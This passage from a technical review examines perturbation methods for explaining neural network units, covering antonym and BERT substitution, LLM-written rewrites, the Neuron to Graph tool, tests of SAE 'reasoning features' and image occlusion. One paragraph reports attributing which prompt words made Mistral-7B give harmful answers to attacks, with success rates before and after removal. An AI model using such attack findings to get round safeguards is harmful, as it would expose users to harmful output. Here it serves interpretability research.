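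They think single substitutions don't help because one missing word does little damage. Deleting a word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points on their three tasks, while LIME's deletions lowered it by 16 to 26. This argument is weaker for a unit, which may depend on one neighbouring word even if the classifier does not. The retraining test also measures which words are useful to a new classifier, which may not be the words the original classifier relied on.

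Replacing a word with an antonym avoids both the original word and its synonyms. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) compared using antonyms from a lexical database with deleting words and with using neutral words from GPT-4o mini. Their method, ConceptX, scores the content words of a prompt by replacing them in many combinations and measuring how much a language model's response changes. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring word from film reviews and measured the change in sentiment. The table shows the average change in probability, with a column for each language model used to compute the scores.

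| Replacement used for scoring | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 |
| Neutral word | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| Antonym | 0.297 | 0.232 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 0.133 |

No replacement was best for both models, and the differences between the three were small compared with their lead over random scores. In a second test, Amara and colleagues looked for the word in a prompt that led Mistral-7B to give a harmful answer. Natural sentences gave no advantage in this test. Removing the word that scored highest under deletion reduced the attacks' success rate from 46.3 to 24.2 per cent, while removing the word that scored highest under replacement with neutral words reduced it to 28.1 per cent.

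Many nouns have no antonym, so ConceptX replaces them with a random word when it edits a prompt. Antonyms also share most of their meaning with the original word. "Cold" is still a temperature, so a unit for temperature words would stay active if "cold" replaced "hot". The "except" neuron would probably stay active on "No one except Tom" too. Antonyms are a good test for a unit that distinguishes praise from criticism, but other units need a replacement that differs from the original in whatever the unit might detect.

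### The model that supplies the words

BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so its suggestions may be poor for a unit that responds to computer code. Kim and colleagues tried four sources of probabilities on film reviews. Treating all tokens as equally likely gave misleading scores, and using each token's overall frequency was only slightly better. Ordinary BERT gave high scores to the important words but also to "film" and "movie". After they trained BERT further on the reviews, the score for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

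They regard the lower scores as more accurate, since neither word should affect the sentiment of a review. But a BERT trained on film reviews is also better at guessing "film", and a higher *p*₀ lowers the score regardless of what the classifier does. So the improvement may partly be another case of the "United States" problem.

Replacement is also harder when the model under study doesn't share BERT's vocabulary. Kim and colleagues built their classifiers to use BERT's tokens, so each candidate fitted one position exactly. A researcher studying a unit in an existing language model can't choose that model's tokens, and a single BERT token may become two there, shifting every later token by one position. BERT also fills each gap with exactly one token, so it can't replace a word with a phrase.

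Using the model under study to propose the words removes both mismatches. A left-to-right model predicts a word only from the text before it, but Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take the later text into account:

*p*(*w* | before, after) = *p*(*w* | before) · *p*(after | before, *w*) / total

The total is the sum of the same product over every word in the vocabulary. Suppose "everyone" has a probability of 0.002 after "Last night", and "except Tom came" has a probability of 0.01 after "Last night everyone". The product is 0.00002. If the corresponding probabilities for "nobody" are 0.001 and 0.005, its product is 0.000005. If the products for all other words are negligible, the total is about 0.000025, so "everyone" gets a probability of 0.8 and "nobody" gets 0.2. The calculation requires one run of the model for every word in the vocabulary at every position.

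Shilpika and colleagues use these probabilities to measure how much each word of a prompt raises the probability of the model's response. They offer the scores as a description of the distribution of text the model has learned, not of how it reaches its decisions. If their sampler were used to study a unit, it would suggest substitutes to which the model itself assigns high probability, but it would still put "United" back when that word was removed from before "States".

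A perturbation can also suit the model under study but be something nobody would write. In one prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct preferred "entence" to the second half of "Passage", producing "Passentence". The model's answer became more coherent after this change.

### Replacements written by large language models

Recent methods use an instruction-following large language model to suggest replacement words. *Why Are You Wrong?* (2025), which explains how models identify 3D objects from a description, compares several pools of replacement words, ranging from any content word in the vocabulary to five words that a language model proposes given the whole sentence.

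*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also tells the language model whether each replacement should keep or change the classifier's label. For each text, the method chooses 20 different sets of words to replace, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes one version for each set, leaving all other words unchanged. Half of the versions should keep the label and half should change it. A simple linear model, fitted to the classifier's outputs on these versions, then gives each word a weight.

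They found that language models often replace a word with a fluent synonym, such as "poor" for "terrible", when the replacement is supposed to change the label. Their prompt therefore forbids synonyms for the important words. This directly addresses the problem of shared properties, but it requires already knowing which property to change. That is easy for sentiment, whereas for an unexplained unit the prompt would have to contain a guess about what the unit detects.

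Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 texts and measured how well its weights separated the words people had marked as important from the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on film reviews and 0.598 on grammar, compared with 0.439 and 0.391 for an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase freely. Keeping the other words fixed seems to help, since a paraphrase changes many things at once.

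These scores measure agreement with people, but a classifier may rely on words that people consider irrelevant. The method also tends to replace words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and Claude can identify which words usually carry sentiment. Some of the agreement could therefore come from Claude's language ability rather than from the classifier.

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) take the opposite approach, replacing each token with those closest to it in meaning, as measured by the distance between their vectors. They sample many responses to the original and altered prompts and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. This measures sensitivity to small changes, which helps show whether a model's legal advice depends on a person's name. If a unit responds to a class of words,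 a word's close neighbours would usually belong to the same class, so swapping them in would hide the unit's dependence on that word.

Fluent text also doesn't guarantee a useful contrast. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods of rewriting a text to change a BERT classifier's output. Language models produced the most natural texts but often failed to change the output. Older methods that use the classifier's internals to substitute words changed it more reliably.

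Models have similar trouble with their own answers. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model was asked to revise a maths problem so that the answer would be 25, but it then answered 26 when given its revision. The result also depended heavily on whether the original answer and the instruction were still in the prompt. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) therefore recommends testing each rewritten text in a new context.

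A failed rewrite does little harm when studying a unit, because the researcher measures the unit's activation on the new text anyway. If a language model rewrites a text to silence the "except" neuron and the neuron keeps firing, the new text is evidence about what the neuron detects. Discarding such failures would leave only the texts that fit the language model's prediction about the neuron.

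## Neuron to Graph, a tool that uses both padding and likely substitutes

Neuron to Graph (N2G), the tool behind the "except" neuron, first replaces each word with a padding token to find which words a neuron's activation depends on. It then uses a language model to look for other words that activate the neuron equally well. Foote and colleagues presented N2G in two 2023 papers, which differ in a few details.

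### From a long text to a graph

N2G starts with texts that strongly activate the neuron and processes them in four stages:

1. Prune: find the token with the highest activation, the key token, and remove its context. Then put the preceding tokens back one at a time until the neuron regains at least half of its original activation.
2. Score: replace each remaining token with a padding token and measure how much of the activation disappears.
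3. Substitute: mask each important token in turn, let BERT or its smaller version DistilBERT suggest likely replacements, and run the network on the new texts.
4. Build the graph: combine the pruned texts and the new ones into a tree of tokens that can predict activations on other text.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4.0 on "Last night everyone except Tom came", 0.5 on "except" alone and 4.0 on "everyone except". Pruning then stops at "everyone except". Pruning can also discard words that matter. If the activation on "everyone except" were only 2.2, "Last night" would be responsible for the other 1.8, but pruning would still discard those words because 2.2 is more than half of 4.0.

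In their first paper, Foote and colleagues define a token's importance as the relative fall in activation, 1 − (activation with the token masked) / (original activation), and treat a token as important if this exceeds 0.75. The second paper inverts the fraction, but its explanation only makes sense for the first paper's formula.

Each path in the tree begins at a token on which the neuron fires and runs backwards through the context. The path keeps important tokens and replaces unimportant ones with wildcards that match any token. The end of the path stores the neuron's activation as a fraction of its maximum. To predict the activation on a token in a new text, the tool looks for a path that matches that token and the ones before it. If no path matches, it predicts zero.

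The graph that people see is a simplified drawing of this tree that leaves out the wildcards, so it can look more general than the tree is. One neuron in layer 4 depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and also on "idae", an ending of many animal family names, which can occur at varying distances. The drawing shows "idae" without a distance, but the tree needs a separate path for every distance because each wildcard stands for exactly one token.

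### When padding and substitutes disagree

Suppose that replacing "everyone" in "everyone except" with a padding token lowers the activation from 4.0 to 0.8. The importance of "everyone" is then 1 − 0.8/4.0 = 0.80, which passes the threshold. DistilBERT suggests three other words, whose probabilities add up to one if we leave out "everyone" itself:

| Substitute | Probability | Activation at "except" |
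|---|---|---|
| anyone | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| none | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| nothing | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The average activation is 0.5 · 3.6 + 0.3 · 3.2 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 2.84, so the same formula gives an importance of 1 − 2.84/4.0 = 0.29, far below the threshold. By the substitution test, the neuron responds to any of a class of words, rather than requiring "everyone" as the padding test implies.

N2G uses the substitutes only to find more texts that activate the neuron. It never calculates the second score, which resembles the one from input marginalization. In the second paper, it keeps a substitute if at least half of the activation remains, which here means at least 2.0. N2G therefore adds "anyone" and "none" to the graph alongside "everyone". The graph describes the neuron better than either score because it shows several members of the class.

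The graph omits "nothing" because it failed the test, so a reader can't distinguish it from the thousands of words that the tool never tried. Yet "nothing" may be the most informative of the three words, since its failure suggests that the neuron responds to groups of people and not to things.

Substitution can therefore only widen a description, because it adds paths and never removes any. N2G also tries substitutes only for words that the padding test has marked as important, so substitution can't correct the test's mistakes. Neuron C, for example, fires on "Faso" after "Burkina" but also after a mask symbol. If it responded to the padding token in the same way, the importance of "Burkina" would be close to zero, so the word would become a wildcard and N2G would never try a real word in its place.

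The tool could also make the opposite mistake. If a neuron fired on "except" after any real word but not after a padding token, the preceding word would seem important. The neuron would also fire with every substitute, so the graph would list the substitutes one by one. It would then predict no activation on "animals except" unless "animals" was among them. A researcher might notice that every substitute worked and conclude that the choice of word doesn't matter, but the tool has no step for this.

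Padding has an advantage for words that always occur together. If it works as a neutral replacement, "Burkina" becomes a wildcard in the graph of neuron A, which responds with or without the word, and a named token in the graph of neuron B, which responds only when the word is present. DistilBERT would probably suggest "Burkina" again as the substitute.

The thresholds also cause some errors. If padding lowers an activation from 4.0 to 1.2, the importance is 0.70 and the word becomes a wildcard. The graph then predicts an activation of 4.0 after any word, even though the neuron lost 70 per cent of its activation in the only test of that position.

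A weak substitute can have the same effect if the tool scores each new text again, as the first paper suggests. Padding the first word of "everyone except" and of "none except" produces the same text, with an activation of 0.8. A substitute with an activation of 2.4 would pass the test, but its importance would be 1 − 0.8/2.4 = 0.67. Its position would become a wildcard, so the graph would predict that the neuron fires on "except" after any word.

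It is also unclear how realistic the substitutes are. In the second paper, the pruned text ends at the key token, so DistilBERT would get only "___ except" as input. "Nothing" is a sensible substitute in that fragment but hardly fits "Last night ___ except Tom came". The lack of context may help, since a language model given less of the sentence is less likely to restore the original word or suggest only similar words. But the new texts are then plausible only as fragments, which is a weaker condition than being in-distribution.

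Replacing one word at a time also misses patterns that involve two words. Foote and colleagues searched the graphs and found a neuron that fires on many unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence, such as "ab … ab". Replacing one "a" breaks the repetition, so it would probably stop the neuron firing, but replacing both with the same new word would preserve the pattern. The graph can only list examples of repeated tokens, and a person has to recognise what they have in common.

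In the second paper, N2G never replaces the key token itself. If the "except" neuron also fires on "but" in "everyone but Tom", N2G can detect this only from another text in which the neuron fires on "but".

### How well the graphs predict activations

Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in their six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. The model uses the SoLU activation function, which reduces how many neurons in a layer fire at once and so tends to make each neuron easier to interpret. They built each graph from ten of the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly and tested it on the other ten, counting an activation above half the maximum as firing.

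Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicts. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Neuron to Graph was compared with two simple baselines. The token lookup stores the highest activation of each token in the ten training texts and ignores the context. The n-gram lookup also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly. The table gives the average F1 on firing tokens.

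| Layer | N2G | Token lookup | N-gram lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G beat both baselines in every layer. In layer 0, its precision was 0.67 and its recall 0.84. The token lookup had a slightly higher recall (0.89) but a precision of only 0.45, while the n-gram lookup had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.13. By layer 5, N2G's precision had fallen to 0.38 and its recall to 0.68. In the first paper, a sample of 50 neurons per layer gave somewhat higher averages, from 0.74 in layer 0 to 0.42 in layer 5. The difference could be due to the sample or to changes in the tool.

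Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to more complex behaviour in later layers. Neurons there often respond to an abstract concept that many words can express, and they need a longer context before they activate. A graph of exact tokens better suits neurons in early layers and neurons that respond to fixed patterns, such as import statements in code.

The test provides little evidence for choosing between padding and substitutes, because neither paper reports a run without the substitution step, even in the appendices. Foote and colleagues take the lower recall in later layers as a sign that substitution is valuable, because ten texts don't cover everything a neuron responds to. But the lower recall only shows that there was more to find. If the tool uses the highest matching prediction, as in the second paper, adding paths can't lower recall, but it can lower precision, which was already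 lower than recall. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether the substitutes raised F1, lowered it or hardly changed it.

The scores also can't show whether a graph is faithful to the model. All the test texts are real, so a graph for neuron A would score the same whether it named "Burkina" or had a wildcard in its place. And since every test text strongly activates the neuron, the scores don't count the graph's false alarms on the many texts where the neuron never fires.

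### Later uses

*DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) put the graphs on a public website where people can search for neurons by token. In the six-layer model, 20 neurons responded to "love", nine to "happy" and none to "morose". Of the eight neurons for "apple", five responded to the company, two responded to the fruit and one was ambiguous. A count of zero is weak evidence that no neuron responds to a word, because a rare word may be missing both from a neuron's ten training texts and from DistilBERT's suggestions.

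*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) reuses only N2G's importance scores, to highlight words in a viewer for the neurons of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Its main method doesn't change the input. It multiplies the vector that reaches a neuron by the neuron's weights, entry by entry, and groups texts with similar results. For one neuron, this revealed a second behaviour that was almost 50 times rarer than the main one and easy to miss. Running N2G on each group separately would make a graph less likely to leave out such a behaviour.

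The first large application of Neuron to Graph to SAE features left out the language model that suggests substitutes, at least as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They wanted to detect overly broad descriptions without much compute. In their example, a feature activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier scoring method gives a high score to a description that covers every "stop". For each GPT-2 small feature, they took up to 16 random texts on which it was active and found the shortest ending of each text that kept at least half of the activation. They then used a padding token to test which positions could become wildcards. They also put a padding token at the beginning to test whether the feature depends on a word's position in the text.

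Without substitutes, a class of words can enter the description only if several of its members occur in those 16 texts. The results varied widely, with one feature's description having a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's 0.06 and 0.05. Gao and colleagues also compared the standard SAE design with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. Descriptions of TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for the standard design, with slightly lower precision. As with neurons, features from earlier layers were easier to describe. They conclude that N2G captures only "very simple patterns".

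These results can't replace the missing comparison because the substitutes are only one of several differences from the original experiment. Gao and colleagues also used random activations instead of the strongest ones and studied features instead of neurons.

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied N2G to features that each describe part of a whole reasoning step instead of a single token. They don't say whether they kept the substitution step. Their autoencoder, built on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, has a target for the sum of all activations in a step, and a lower target forces it to use its features more sparingly. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100.

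| Target | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition and school maths (Numina) | Code (OpenCodeInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 76.2 |
| 5 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 52.7 | 64.0 | 36.8 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores at a target of 3 to a lack of room, which forces several concepts into one feature. But a feature that is active most of the time is also easier to predict, as Gao and colleagues pointed out for their densest autoencoder. On the school maths problems, an average step activated 29 per cent of the Qwen features, and different steps shared many of them. Some of the high F1 at a target of 10 may therefore come from features that are active on many steps, regardless of the words in those steps.

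## Testing a description on other texts, inserted words and written sentences

Foote and colleagues tested their graphs on texts from the same collection that supplied the examples. A description that does well on those texts can still fail on other kinds. To check for this, researchers test the description on other collections, insert words that seem to trigger the unit into unrelated texts, or have a language model write test sentences.

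### One neuron in three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that what a neuron appears to detect can change with the collection of texts it is tested on, even though the model stays the same. They use "neuron" for a single entry of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 had its highest activations on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, its highest activations were on those that open with a date. In novels, they were on sentences about people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

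Many other neurons behaved similarly. In 20 of 25 cases, both annotators found a pattern in the ten sentences from one collection that activated a neuron most strongly, compared with 4 of 29 random sets of ten sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Arbitrary directions in BERT's vectors produced patterns about as often as neurons did (27 of 33), so a clear pattern is not evidence that a unit has a special role.

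Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to come from the same cluster and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest cluster differs between collections. Still, for 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency changed steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections, compared with 23 to 30 per cent in any single collection.

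Differences in activation strength may explain part of the effect. In 62 per cent of comparisons between two collections, all ten top activations in one were weaker than all ten in the other. Some of the conflicting patterns may therefore describe a neuron's moderate activations rather than its strongest ones.

"In-distribution" is therefore incomplete without saying which distribution. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, where a sentence that opens with a date is as ordinary as one about a man with a briefcase. But replacing single words in a question about a song with likely alternatives would mostly produce other questions about songs, which would not reveal that the neuron also responds to dates.

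### Sentences written to test a description

Written sentences can test a description on cases that a collection of texts rarely contains. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, with descriptions GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Each description came with a score, the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the description. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

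For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the description covered and put each into a sentence. Only 64 per cent of these words and phrases activated the neuron. The researchers also searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. The descriptions covered only 50 per cent of these words. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

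The original score missed such errors because it used only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 per cent. A description that is half wrong can therefore get a perfect score. If half of the written sentences contain "2001", the error is obvious because the neuron doesn't fire on that year.

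These sentences are ordinary English, so strange input can't explain the failures. But the test was strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while the descriptions were based largely on strong activations. Vague wording was also a problem, since more than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues left out sentences that were ambiguous in this way.

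### Trigger words in unrelated text

A more recent test concerns SAE features that seem to detect reasoning. Several research groups had found such features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "wait", "but" and "let". They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions:

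- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, each at most 64 tokens long, and recorded a feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread:

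*d* = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The researchers took the top 100 features as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the collection of reasoning texts or the ranking method. The main results cover 14 of these, with two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The collection also affected which features ranked highest. When the researchers switched from maths solutions to reasoning on general questions, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features in the Gemma 3 models stayed in the top 100.

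For each candidate feature, they found the words in the reasoning texts that activated it most strongly on average. They then inserted a few of these words, usually three, into general text and compared 500 changed passages with 500 unchanged ones, again using Cohen's *d*. They tried eight ways of inserting words and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect. The table adds up the results from the 14 main configurations, in which some features appear more than once.

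| Effect of the inserted words | *d* | Share of 1,400 candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues summarise this as 45 to 90 per cent of candidates responding, counting the small effects. Results were weaker for the older Gemma 2 models, where 43 to 56 per cent responded and very few effects were large. Two other ways of ranking the candidates gave 95 and 96 per cent on one Gemma 3 model.

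Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose reasoning produces an activation vector with two components of equal size. One is a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction with a strength of 1. The other is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread over 100 directions with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. An SAE's penalty on activations reduces every strength by a fixed amount and sets strengths below that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7. Almost all of the other 100 strengths fall to zero, and less than 0.3 per cent of their combined squared strength survives. The researchers present this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments, since it leaves out how an SAE trains.

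### Bare words and words in their usual context

Three stray words at the front make a general passage odd, and a feature might respond to the oddness instead of the words. The experiment can't fully rule this out because it compared the changed passages with unchanged ones. A better control would be to insert three words on which the feature doesn't normally fire. The words probably caused the large effects, since they were the ones on which each feature had been most active in real reasoning. Oddness is a more plausible explanation for the small effects.

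Some of the eight methods inserted bare words at the start of the passage, scattered them through it, listed them with commas or substituted them for other words. Others inserted common two- or three-word sequences, or a trigger word with the words that usually precede it. Comparing these methods gives the closest available comparison of less and more natural perturbations on the same features. Ma and colleagues report the results for one configuration, a middle layer of the larger Gemma 3 model with the maths solutions. Bare words at the start had the largest effect for 69.7 per cent of the features, while methods that kept a word's usual context had the largest effect for only a small fraction.

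They conclude that the mere presence of the words is usually enough. If the features had needed the usual context, keeping it should have strengthened the response, and if odd text had disrupted them, bare words should have done worse. But the comparison was uneven, because the bare-word methods inserted three different trigger words, while a single three-word sequence may contain only one. Only the highest activation in a passage counted, so any one of the three words could raise the result. Words such as "First" also belong at the start of a text, so the winning method may have been more natural in that respect than inserting a whole phrase halfway through. Counting which method came first also doesn't show by how much it won.

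Even the more natural methods produced text very unlike ordinary writing, because they inserted a fragment of reasoning into an unrelated passage. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how the features would respond to the same words in a sentence that someone might write.

The same configuration shows how large the response was. The table gives activations across the 100 candidates, using the most effective method for each.

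| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| General text with inserted words | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Ma and colleagues write that inserting words raises activations to the level seen on real reasoning. This is nearly true of the mean, where insertion closes 94 per cent of the gap, but it closes only 36 per cent of the gap between the medians. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the mean. For a typical feature, the inserted words seem to explain part of the response to reasoning but leave most of it unexplained.

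Choosing the best of eight methods also favours finding an effect. The result shows that at least one way of inserting the words activates the feature, which is enough to reject the claim that only reasoning does, but it overstates how strongly the feature responds to those words in general. Chance is a smaller concern. With 500 passages on each side, it moves *d* by only about 0.06, so even the best of eight attempts would rarely reach 0.2 by chance alone.

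### Counterexamples written by a language model

Inserted words had a negligible effect on 364 of the 1,400 candidates. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these in each configuration, 248 in all, with text written by the language model Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, the procedure was as follows:

1. Gemini sees the feature's top words and some reasoning texts with the activation at every token, and proposes what the feature detects.
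2. It writes five texts that fit this description but contain no reasoning, and rewords five pieces of reasoning to avoid the described pattern while keeping their meaning.
3. The researchers run the model on all ten and measure the feature's highest activation in each.
4. The process repeats up to ten times and stops early once there are three successes of each kind.

A text without reasoning counts as a success if the activation exceeds half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples. A reworded text counts if the activation stays below 5 per cent of that maximum. For a feature with a maximum of 600, the activation must be above 300 in the first case and below 30 in the second. Gemini then makes the final classification based on all the results.

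None of the 248 features passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the features from the other models or ranking methods passed either. According to an appendix that counts 153 features, the search needed no more than two rounds for 75 per cent of them.

One feature, for example, responded to the phrase "First, I need to". Its activation was about 677 both in reasoning about a sum and in a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table". The text about the table is plain English, so oddness can't explain why the feature activated. The feature did not activate on a reworded solution that starts with Olivia's 7 marbles, adds the 2 she found and gets 9, even though that solution contains every step of the original.

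Some of the written texts are less natural. In one, the narrator needs to consider "the existential dread of a melted snowman". Another crams words like "indicates", "constitutes" and "eggs" into a description of a garden and puts asterisks around them. Such texts are closer to word insertion with correct grammar than to what a person would write.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One text "without reasoning" describes someone working out which car tyre needs air, which involves at least a little reasoning. One reworded text replaces a plan for thinking about the ethics of AI with a plain statement that biased training data is a major risk. The new text states a conclusion without the thinking, so even a feature that tracked reasoning should stop activating on it. The marbles example is much better evidence.

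A search that stops after three successes shows that counterexamples exist but not how common they are. A feature that fired on 95 per cent of all reasoning and 1 per cent of other text would be quite a good detector, but it could still fail this test. The researchers also ran no positive control, such as a feature already known to track a concept reliably, so it is unclear whether any feature could pass ten rounds of testing by a capable language model. The results justify rejecting the label "reasoning feature" in the strict sense the researchers defined, but they don't measure how well these features separate reasoning from ordinary text.

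Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers might select by comparing activations. Some features may respond both to phrases typical of reasoning and to the reasoning itself, and a model may spread information about reasoning over many features.

The most useful result for choosing between natural and unnatural inputs is that full sentences activated features that had barely responded to inserted words. This makes sense if a feature needs a phrase such as "First, I need to", which is longer than any of the inserted sequences. A researcher who had used only insertion would have concluded that these features depend on something deeper than wording. But the comparison again isn't quite fair, because insertion had to raise the average activation over 500 passages, while Gemini could write up to 50 texts and learn from the results, and only three had to activate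 the feature. The researchers didn't try written texts on the features that had responded to insertion, so we can't tell how often the two tests would agree.

### Rewriting a text to remove one property

A language model can also remove the described property from an existing text and leave the rest unchanged, instead of writing a new text. Unlike replacing a single word, this can remove a property that is spread over several words. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their detectors use SAE features to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a short description of each feature. The researchers gave the same model a text and one description and asked it to remove only that property. They used 1,000 peer reviews of scientific papers and 1,000 other texts, with up to 50 features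 per text.

To compare features, they divided each change in activation by the feature's average activation, so 1 means a change equal to that average. When the description was accurate, the described feature changed by 0.55 to 0.74 in the peer reviews, depending on the detector, and the other active features changed by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. In the general texts, the described feature changed by 0.37 to 0.63 and the others by 0.12 to 0.27. The results varied widely between individual features, as these examples show.

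| Description | Change in this feature | Average change in other active features |
|---|---|---|
| The word "paper" in academic reviews | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| "Potential" and "potentially" | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Introductory phrases and transitions | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Full stops and apostrophes | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The measure does not distinguish a rise in activation from a fall, so a large change supports the description only if the activation fell. A small change could mean either that the description is wrong or that the property is still in the text. Dugan and colleagues attribute the low values for punctuation to the second cause, because a rewrite that keeps the meaning usually still needs full stops. This is a general limit of natural perturbations. Deleting every full stop would be an easy, direct test of the description, but it would produce text that few people write.

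The small changes in other features also add up. In the peer reviews, one detector used about 50 active features per text. If the other 49 each change by 0.14, their changes total almost 7, compared with 0.74 for the intended one. This matters most to someone who wants to know how a feature affects the detector's classification. For someone explaining when the feature itself fires, the concern is that the rewrite may have removed something else that must be present for it to fire.

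*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) tries to control rewrites by telling the language model to change nothing beyond the requested edit, not even awkward phrasing, and by letting it declare an edit impossible. A second model then judges the result, and automatic checks reject rewrites for problems such as a length below 0.75 times or above 1.3 times that of the original. When the rewrites are used to test a unit's description, such checks should use only the text, so that rewrites that contradict the description are kept.

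Even a careful rewrite may not separate properties that occur together. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for superficial patterns that text classifiers rely on, gives an example of a rewrite meant to remove a contrast between absolute words such as "all" and "neither" while preserving a contradiction between two sentences. The rewrite did so, but it also removed three other patterns. If a unit stopped activating after such an edit, the loss of any of the four patterns could be the reason.

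Removing a property also can't show that a description is too broad. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", in a collection where "Tom" never appears anywhere else. The description would probably be "the word Tom", and it would get a perfect score. Removing "Tom" would stop the feature from firing and seem to confirm the description. To find the missing condition, a test would have to keep "Tom" and change the greeting, for instance to "Goodbye Tom", which is natural English even though the collection doesn't contain it. When Dugan and colleagues informally checked some of their own descriptions against search patterns, about half were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

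## Covering, repainting and generating images

An image network needs a value for every pixel, so a researcher who wants to remove part of a photograph has to put something else in its place. The simplest choice is a plain grey square. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trace the idea to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 moved such a square across photographs and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. The same test works for a unit:

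1. Record the unit's activation on the original photograph.
2. Cover the top left corner with the square, run the network and record the activation again.
3. Move the square a few pixels and repeat until it has covered every part of the photograph.
4. Colour each position by how far the activation fell.

A square 50 pixels wide that moves ten pixels at a time has 18 positions in each direction on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so the map takes 324 runs of the network. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4.0 on a photograph of a dog. If the activation drops to 0.5 when the square covers the snout and to 3.9 when the square covers some grass, the map shows a fall of 3.5 at the snout and 0.1 at the grass.

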